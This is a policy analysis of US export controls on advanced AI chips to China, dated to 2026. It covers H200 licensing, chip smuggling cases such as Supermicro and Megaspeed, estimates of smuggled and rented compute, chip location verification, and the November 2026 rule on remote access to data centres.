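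More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Being on that list doesn't by itself rule out a licence, because the January rule defines military users separately. Tencent was already on the list, but the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after BIS had approved their chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If he did, staff may not have checked the certifications carefully.

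Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and none had arrived by mid-May. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The first sizeable deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

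| Stage | Number of chips | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested (Nvidia and AMD) | Over 3.4 million | To 11 May 2026 | Associated Press |
| Approved by BIS (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 | To 11 May 2026 | Associated Press |
| Booked by Nvidia as sales | About 89,000, if all were H200s at $27,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Calculated from Financial Express and ServerNews |
| Stored in Hong Kong (H200) | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 | AsiaOne |
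| On the mainland (H200) | About 10,000 at each of several companies | Early November 2026 | AsiaOne |

Beijing is responsible for most of the gap between approvals and deliveries. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each H200 purchase individually. In January it seemed willing to let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s, but Chinese companies later pulled back after official guidance. A Khaleej Times source said that unspecified changes on the American side were partly responsible. The inspection of the chips in the United States may be another reason. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* notes that Chinese officials reportedly feared it could leave hidden weaknesses in them.

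Reuters' figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, republished in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, covering the H200 and other chips of its generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have brought in about $16 billion. AMD held around 225,000 of the approvals, so Nvidia had permission for at most 655,000 chips by May. For the Reuters figure to be right, nearly all of those would have had to reach Hong Kong in the four months after Kessler called shipments trivial.

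Nvidia may not have recorded the chips as sold yet, for example because distributors are holding them until Beijing lets the buyers take them, or the number may be too high. The mainland figure has better support, since separate reports in August and November both put individual deliveries at about 10,000.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

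### The licensed chips against a year of Huawei's output

An H200 counts as one H100 equivalent (H100e). Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output vary. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts Huawei's capacity at about 750,000 chips for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be 600,000 H100e if every chip matched the Ascend 910C, which is about 0.8 times as fast as an H100, or about 380,000 if every chip were the newer 950PR, which is only about half as fast as an H100 at 8 bits.

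| H200s | H100e | Share of Huawei's year, if all 910C | Share of Huawei's year, if all 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (five companies with 10,000 each) | 50,000 | 8% | 13% |
| 75,000 (one customer's licence) | 75,000 | 13% | 20% |
| 600,000 (reported in Hong Kong) | 600,000 | 100% | 158% |
| 880,000 (all approvals, counted as H200s) | 880,000 | 147% | 232% |

The figure in the last row is slightly too low, because each MI325X equals about 1.3 H100e. So if Liang's figure is right, BIS approved more computing power in five months than Huawei can make in a year, and the chips that had reached the mainland by November provided as much computing power as Huawei makes in a month or two.

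### What the chips would add at once

Opponents of the sales point to this immediate gain. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the sales risked "turbo-charging" China's pursuit of military dominance, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The House Select Committee on China (2025) told the Commerce Department that total computing power drives AI progress more than each chip's theoretical efficiency does. Feith (2026) similarly told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power is likely to be the deciding factor in the competition with China.

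With 75,000 H200s, a company could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 195 days. With 10,000, it would need four years, or five months for a run a tenth the size. One fully delivered licence would therefore have given a Chinese company enough computing power to train a mid-2025 frontier model. The deliveries Beijing allowed are more useful for experiments and smaller models than for a run of that size.

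The sales would also supply memory that China can't yet make in quantity. The US separately bars HBM sales to China, but every H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, which the buyer can use without removing them from the chip. HBM3E is two generations newer than the HBM2E in Huawei's 910C. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have a combined memory bandwidth of 2.9 million terabytes a second, compared with 2.4 million for a year of Huawei's output if all of it were 910Cs.

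FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that even small sales help the Chinese military and AI companies because the chips make up for the lower quality of Chinese ones. DeepSeek's experience partly supports this. The company reportedly failed several times to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's. A few thousand good training chips, though too few for a frontier cluster, are therefore worth more to such a company than their share of China's computing power suggests.

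### Do the sales keep China dependent?

Trump's main argument was that selling H200s would reduce demand for Chinese chips and keep American companies ahead. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite and retune it to use another company's chips. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue and customers who would find faults in its products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Beijing a good reason to stop Chinese developers from buying American technology when he said in July 2025 that he wanted them "addicted" to it.

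Licensed sales to China hold Huawei back only if each one replaces a Huawei sale. Suppose a Chinese company buys 75,000 H200s. If each H200 replaces a 910C that Huawei would otherwise have made, China gains only 15,000 H100 equivalents overall. If Huawei still makes and sells as many 910Cs as it would have without the H200 sales, China gains all 75,000.

The evidence suggests that Nvidia's chips would mostly add to Huawei's sales rather than replace them. In the leaked transcript, Liang said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had got 16,000, or 8%, so production, rather than demand, limits Huawei's sales.

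Beijing's restrictions protect Huawei further. According to The Information, as relayed by AsiaOne, Chinese officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with total approvals possibly below 200,000, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. This gives China H200s for training, the work Huawei's chips do worst, and keeps the inference market for domestic suppliers. ServerNews reports that officials had earlier considered making companies buy some Chinese chips with every H200 order, which would have tied each American sale to a sale for Huawei or another Chinese maker.

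The claim that Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's software has better support. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, mainly for inference. Nvidia can sell this workstation card without breaking the US controls, but it warned that buyers might get only 5% to 10% of their orders. Chinese companies still badly wanted Nvidia's products after four years of controls and more than a year of official discouragement.

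But these orders weaken the case for licensing the H200. The attachment to Nvidia has survived with hardly any H200s, and cards that run the same software can help maintain it. These cards are poorly suited to frontier training because Nvidia didn't design them to be linked in large clusters, but three million of them would still add a great deal of inference capacity.

Supporters of the sales can reply that Chinese developers' attachment to Nvidia is weakening. Huawei has gained market share, and DeepSeek now reportedly uses Huawei's chips for inference. This shift is a real drawback of refusing to sell, but an American licence can slow it only if Beijing lets the chips in. Dependence is also useful to Washington mainly because it lets Washington threaten to cut off supplies, and a company that already has 10,000 H200s doesn't lose much when Nvidia stops shipping.

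### What the sales earned

The $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. A 25% tariff on that amount would bring the government at most $600 million. The possible revenue was much larger, since Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion for 2026. However, some of those sales would have replaced others, because making a new H200 uses manufacturing capacity and memory that could go into chips for customers elsewhere. Selling an old H200 from stock adds revenue with little loss of other sales.

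### Choosing the next chip to license

Licensing chips once they are a fixed number of generations old is a poor rule, because Nvidia is improving faster than Huawei. Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. A Blackwell chip will be too in a few years, and it may still be far better than anything China can make in volume. Moolenaar's comparison with Chinese production is harder to make, but it measures what the sale would add.

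Officials also need to cap each buyer's total across all suppliers and subsidiaries, and to release that total in stages. US licensing treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there already count as exported to China. If the reports are right, Beijing can let in chips equivalent to about a year of Huawei's output whenever it likes, even though Nvidia has decided to stop shipping. BIS could have approved 10,000 chips at a time, releasing each batch only once the previous one was running in the data centre named on the licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the restrictions on older chips did not need to be tightened further.

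## Detecting and stopping smuggled chips

Only about 50,000 licensed H200s seem to have reached mainland China by November 2026. Smugglers had probably brought in more than ten times as much computing power as those chips provide by the end of 2025. Defendants have admitted some of the facts about this smuggling, but much of the evidence consists of unproven allegations by prosecutors or reporters.

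### How chips leave the legal supply chain

In the public cases, a company that looks like an ordinary customer buys chips or servers and names an acceptable final user to the seller. Someone later in the supply chain then ships the goods to China, often through a third country and under a false description. The first sale can look legal because a sale inside the United States needs no export licence, and until November 2026 most sales to Singapore or Malaysia didn't need one either.

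In the best-established case, a small one, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100s and H200s. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a North Carolina supplier between October 2024 and May 2025, and that about $50 million worth reached China. Hao Global had been inactive for ten years and operated from a vacant office. The prosecutor called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The company's money came from companies and people with ties to China.

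A supplier that looked into Hao Global's finances would have had good reason to refuse the order. But many checks consist of collecting declarations, and Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips needed a licence to leave the country. A seller's liability also depends largely on what it knows, so a salesperson with a large order has a reason not to ask too much. Nvidia often sells its chips to server makers and distributors, who deal with the final customer.

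### The Supermicro case

Checks are weaker still if someone at the seller helps the buyer. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that they conspired to send servers to China without licences (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

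The $2.5 billion that press reports often give as the size of the scheme is what a South-East Asian company paid for servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment gives a figure for only part of the diversion, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors also allege that most of the other servers went to China, reasoning that the buyer had no room to store or use so many.

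According to the indictment, a Commerce Department inspection failed to detect that servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers carrying labels from the real ones. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun then allegedly lied to the officer who came to inspect them.

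Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was postponed to March 2027. Tom's Hardware also reports that the servers went to Alibaba through a Thai company. Alibaba denies receiving them.

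Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the company cut ties with all three men and said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers didn't know about the alleged scheme. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore has its own investigation and complained in November that Supermicro had given it only limited help, which the company disputes.

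### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is much less direct. Senator Cotton's office (2025) describes it as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or waiting for installation. Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and that its business is lawful.

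The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but announced no charges.

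The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government calls the accusation groundless. A few days before Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security were compromised, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. The board reinstated him on 23 November. The reported relationship may help to explain why investigators took an interest in Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, but it is not evidence that any chip went to China.

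Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained on 13 November that Commerce had not yet put Megaspeed on the Entity List. He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said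 Apex had never diverted controlled chips.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because Commerce left out the "Footnote 4" designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, such as the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing does matter for training-class GPUs, because Commerce now applies a presumption of denial to licence applications. McGuire's objection still holds for weaker chips made abroad.

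### Counting the smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power of chips smuggled to China through 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

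Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity. Its diversion estimate starts from about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100 equivalents) that court documents or press investigations describe as diverted or missing.

| Case in the list | H100e counted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked sales | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, company denies wrongdoing |
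| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |
| All others | About 28,000 | Court cases and press reports |

Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips on the list. According to a plea deal, 1,776 of the chips ended up in China, but these are less than 1% of the total. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted, and that possibly none of the missing Megaspeed chips were. It also applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports.

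Epoch AI then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. That share is unknown, so Epoch AI uses an estimate with a median of about 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). The estimate draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are rather distant comparisons. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also uncover earlier shipments.

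The result of the diversion estimate is a median of 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25%, this implies that the model treats roughly 133,000 of the 282,000 H100e as having really arrived. Changing the detection rate alone has a large effect:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 133,000 H100e on the list arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
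| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 | 350,000 |

New cases won't necessarily settle which row is right. Without the Supermicro case, the listed cases would total half as many H100e, so one indictment can double the detected amount. A big case may mean that investigators have now found most of the smuggling, or that other operations of the same size are still running.

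The resale estimate is based on the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers need to advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers, based on newspaper investigations that found 70 to 100, and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year, but so would ten dealers at the top of the sales range.

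For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of dealers and allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States was blocking the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips entered China in those months. Epoch AI also adds chips that end users import without a dealer, which it thinks are about 18% of the total. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

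Epoch AI combined the diversion and resale estimates by running a simulation that drew random values for each uncertain input, then averaged the results with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the interval, and the lower end of 290,000 is higher than the lower end of either estimate. The interval is probably too narrow, because the two methods could share errors. Some cases appear in both lists, and both methods rely on some of the same journalism.

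| Estimate, in H100e (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Estimates from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, agree fairly well with Epoch AI's. This agreement confirms less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. The estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

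Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce this gap, because smugglers have much more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro entry, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

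Some of the gap could have innocent explanations. China may record a server shipped from Singapore as Malaysian because a factory in Malaysia assembled it, and not every server contains AI chips. The 180,000 and the 282,000 can't simply be added together, because both may include some of the same machines.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found far less by tracing individual shipments. It identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. These figures show how little of the trade appears in documents that name the chip, so they are of almost no help in estimating its total size.

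Even perfect enforcement would have had a limited effect on how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones. If smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing power, stopping all of them would have meant that Chinese developers needed methods 1.5 times as efficient to make up for the loss. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, that adds a little over four months to the time a Chinese developer needs to match an American model. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, it adds less than three months. The actual delay would depend on which companies had the smuggled chips.

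### Licences for five countries

BIS chose Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil for the November 2026 licence requirement because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. According to Tom's Hardware, American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, so Google or Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

The main benefit of requiring a licence is that officials look at the buyer before the chips leave. The company in the Supermicro case would have had to explain why it wanted $2.5 billion of servers. Hsu probably would not have applied, since he was already lying on his shipping papers. But sending chips to Singapore without a licence would have been an offence in itself, so US customs could have stopped them immediately, and prosecutors would not have had to prove where the chips went next.

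The requirement also makes it somewhat easier politically for governments in the region to act. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs found AI chips worth about $13 million in June 2026, in 72 servers declared as computer parts. If each server held eight H100s, matching Epoch AI's median estimate would take more than 1,100 such seizures.

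Smugglers can move to other countries. C4ADS traced routes involving three countries, and two of them, Vietnam and India, are not among the five, although Vietnam already faced chip licensing under older rules. The exemption also treats American companies as safe customers, but Hao Global was American.

The licence requirement burdens honest local companies, which have to wait for BIS while their American competitors don't. If BIS takes months to answer, some of them will rent from those competitors or buy Chinese chips. If it approves nearly everything quickly, the licence does little more than create a record. BIS staff have reportedly been pressured to speed up H200 approvals, so quick approval of nearly everything is a real possibility.

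### Inspections and the people to do them

Inspectors can detect a large diversion with few checks if they choose the chips themselves. Suppose an inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from Megaspeed's import records and asks to see those chips. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips are missing, the chance that all ten are present is about 1%. If only 5% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 60 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

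Checking serial numbers against a list works only if the labels belong to the chips inside. In a warehouse of dummy servers with genuine labels, every serial number would match. To detect dummies, an inspector has to have the servers switched on and read the identity from the processors themselves. A seller that installs the servers could do the same remotely and more often.

BIS has too few people to visit many sites. In 2025 it reportedly had a single export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. Hiring more officers would cost little compared with the value of the chips, since $510 million of servers is worth enough to fund a large inspection programme for years.

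But the Megaspeed case suggests that more inspectors won't be enough. Agents had visited the company and Nvidia had stopped selling to it by June 2025, yet the Entity List decision came 17 months later. The delay may have been due to prosecutors wanting to protect their investigation or, as Trump suggested, to relations with China, and extra staff would not have fixed either problem.

### Checking where a chip is

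Location verification would let a seller or government check a chip without visiting it. A satellite positioning receiver is a poor choice for this, because the signal is weak indoors and easy to fake. The more promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
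3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the total time.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a buyer claims to have a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in Singapore. If the answer comes back over fibre in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and its owner could delay the answer but not speed it up. Radio is faster than fibre, but even a radio signal travelling at the speed of light in air can't return a 2-millisecond answer from more than 300 kilometres away.

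Ordinary network delays make a chip look further away than it is, so the trusted servers have to be fairly close to it. The method is also less useful near a border, because a chip shown to be within 200 kilometres of Hanoi could still be in China.

The method fails if a smuggler can extract a chip's secret key, because an ordinary computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China. Extracting keys from thousands of chips, one at a time, would be far more work than moving labels. Nvidia's H100 and later chips already contain keys for proving their identity to customers, so they could probably use this method with new software.

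A smuggled chip can also stop responding to verification checks, so verification doesn't prevent smuggling, but it quickly alerts the seller to a problem. In the Supermicro case, the seller would have noticed within weeks that thousands of servers weren't responding, whereas the inspection took place months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025. Some chips that don't respond will be broken or in storage, and an inspector would have to visit to find out. The check is effective if there is a penalty for failing to respond, such as refusing the buyer's next order.

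Nvidia has developed optional location software, but opposes hidden controls that would let someone else switch off its chips. Location checks don't require such controls, but they would still confirm some of Beijing's fears about tracking and might make Chinese officials even less willing to let in licensed H200s. That would hurt Nvidia's sales, but would hardly undermine a policy meant to limit China's computing power.

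The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled chips within six months of becoming law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with. In mid-November 2026, ETV Bharat still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate. BIS could require regular location checks without waiting for Congress by making them a condition of each licence, which buyers in five more countries now need.

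## Controlling chips that are rented abroad

A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, where the buyer said it would be, but it can't show whether engineers in Shanghai are using it over the internet. Lawyers generally considered this remote use legal until November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences for chips going to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

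### Why the shipping rules didn't cover renting

Suppose a Malaysian company bought Nvidia servers and installed them in Johor. A Chinese developer then rented 5,000 of the chips, uploaded its training data and software, and downloaded the finished weights a few months later. The chips never left Malaysia, and the United States wasn't enforcing any control on weights, so export law treated the rental as a service.

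BIS had taken this view since January 2009, before anyone was renting thousands of chips to train a language model. That month it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to US export rules. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not send "any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

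Renting also gave Chinese companies better chips than they could buy. Each could buy at most 75,000 H200s from Nvidia, and only with a licence, but could rent any number of the newer Blackwells without one.

### What Chinese companies have trained this way

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle and Google in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. SemiAnalysis reportedly expected ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle, in South-East Asia, to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300s in the summer of 2026. That equals well over 500,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under a month.

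Other known rentals are much smaller. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train models for finance and science. If those chips were B200s, the Grok 4 training run would take nearly eight years on them. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, on which the same run would take about 14 months.

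These reports are good evidence that the companies had access to the chips, but they provide little information about the size of each training run, because companies also use rented chips for experiments and to serve customers outside China.

### How much computing power they rent

The cloud companies may know how much they rent to Chinese customers, but they don't publish it. In June 2026 they had no binding duty to verify who their customers were or to tell the government, according to CNAS (2026).

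King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that cloud companies have set aside for American frontier developers leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers leaves about 9 million that a Chinese company could in principle rent. The lower limit is based on rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower limit if those reports are accurate.

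The true figure may well be higher than 670,000. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle would account for most of that number if it reached its expected size. But some of the reported deals are for data centres that weren't yet running, so the true figure could also be lower. King reports that ChinaTalk's analysts got about 1 million H100e from a simulation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't get a credible number without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

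The Institute for Progress puts rented chips at about a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026. King calculates that 670,000 rented H100e would add more than 60% to what China owns, which makes the rented share about 38%. The difference could be mostly about how many chips China owns. King's percentage implies about 1.1 million H100e, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about 2 million. Adding 670,000 rented H100e to Epoch AI's figure gives a rented share of about a quarter, which matches the Institute for Progress's estimate.

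The lag formula used earlier for a shortage of computing power gives a rough idea of what losing all the rented chips would cost.

| Estimate | Rented chips, compared with what China owns | Extra lag if methods improve 3x a year | Extra lag at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | One third | 3 months | 2 months |
| King, lower limit | 60% | 5 months | 3 months |
| ChinaTalk | 80% | 6 months | 4 months |

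The lag would be longer for a company such as ByteDance, which rents far more than most Chinese developers do.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS adds up the chips at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are only linked digitally.

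It isn't entirely clear whose rentals count towards the total. WilmerHale describes the total as all covered companies' access at a data centre, in which case two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on "a" company from a restricted country, and advises data centres to track each customer group.

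The seller also has to look past the data centre's direct customers, because the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or supplies models to it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the data centre's checks must also cover direct and indirect ownership or control, so that companies can't avoid the rule through spin-offs. It is not entirely clear whether the rule covers a Singaporean company with a large Chinese shareholder but no Chinese parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule as covering any company that Chinese owners control, while most of the other law firms mention only headquarters and ultimate parents.

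"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The seller is supposed to collect and keep the results of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre won't or can't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. A buyer's silence is therefore enough to require the seller to stop, while the inspectors in the Supermicro case had to prove that a buyer was lying.

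The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre installs chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. National Law Review (2026) explains that a seller who ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule. WilmerHale notes that this licence requirement, unlike the one for five countries, does not exempt American cloud companies' data centres abroad.

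| Customer of a foreign data centre, except in the last row | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| Japanese company using 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| Singaporean company under a Chinese investor's control but with no Chinese parent, renting 1,000 H100s | Law firms' readings differ |
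| Chinese retailer using 1,000 H100s only to rank its products | Probably not, if the seller reports it to BIS |
| Chinese company renting 700 H100s from each of two unlinked providers | No |
| Chinese company renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia | No |

The retailer benefits from an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content for users. The system must do nothing else, and the exception doesn't cover anything that generates text, images or software. ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommender systems, probably has the most to gain. But Katten points out that the document is inconsistent, because the rule itself exempts these systems while BIS says in the introduction that their operators may continue for only 90 days without a licence.

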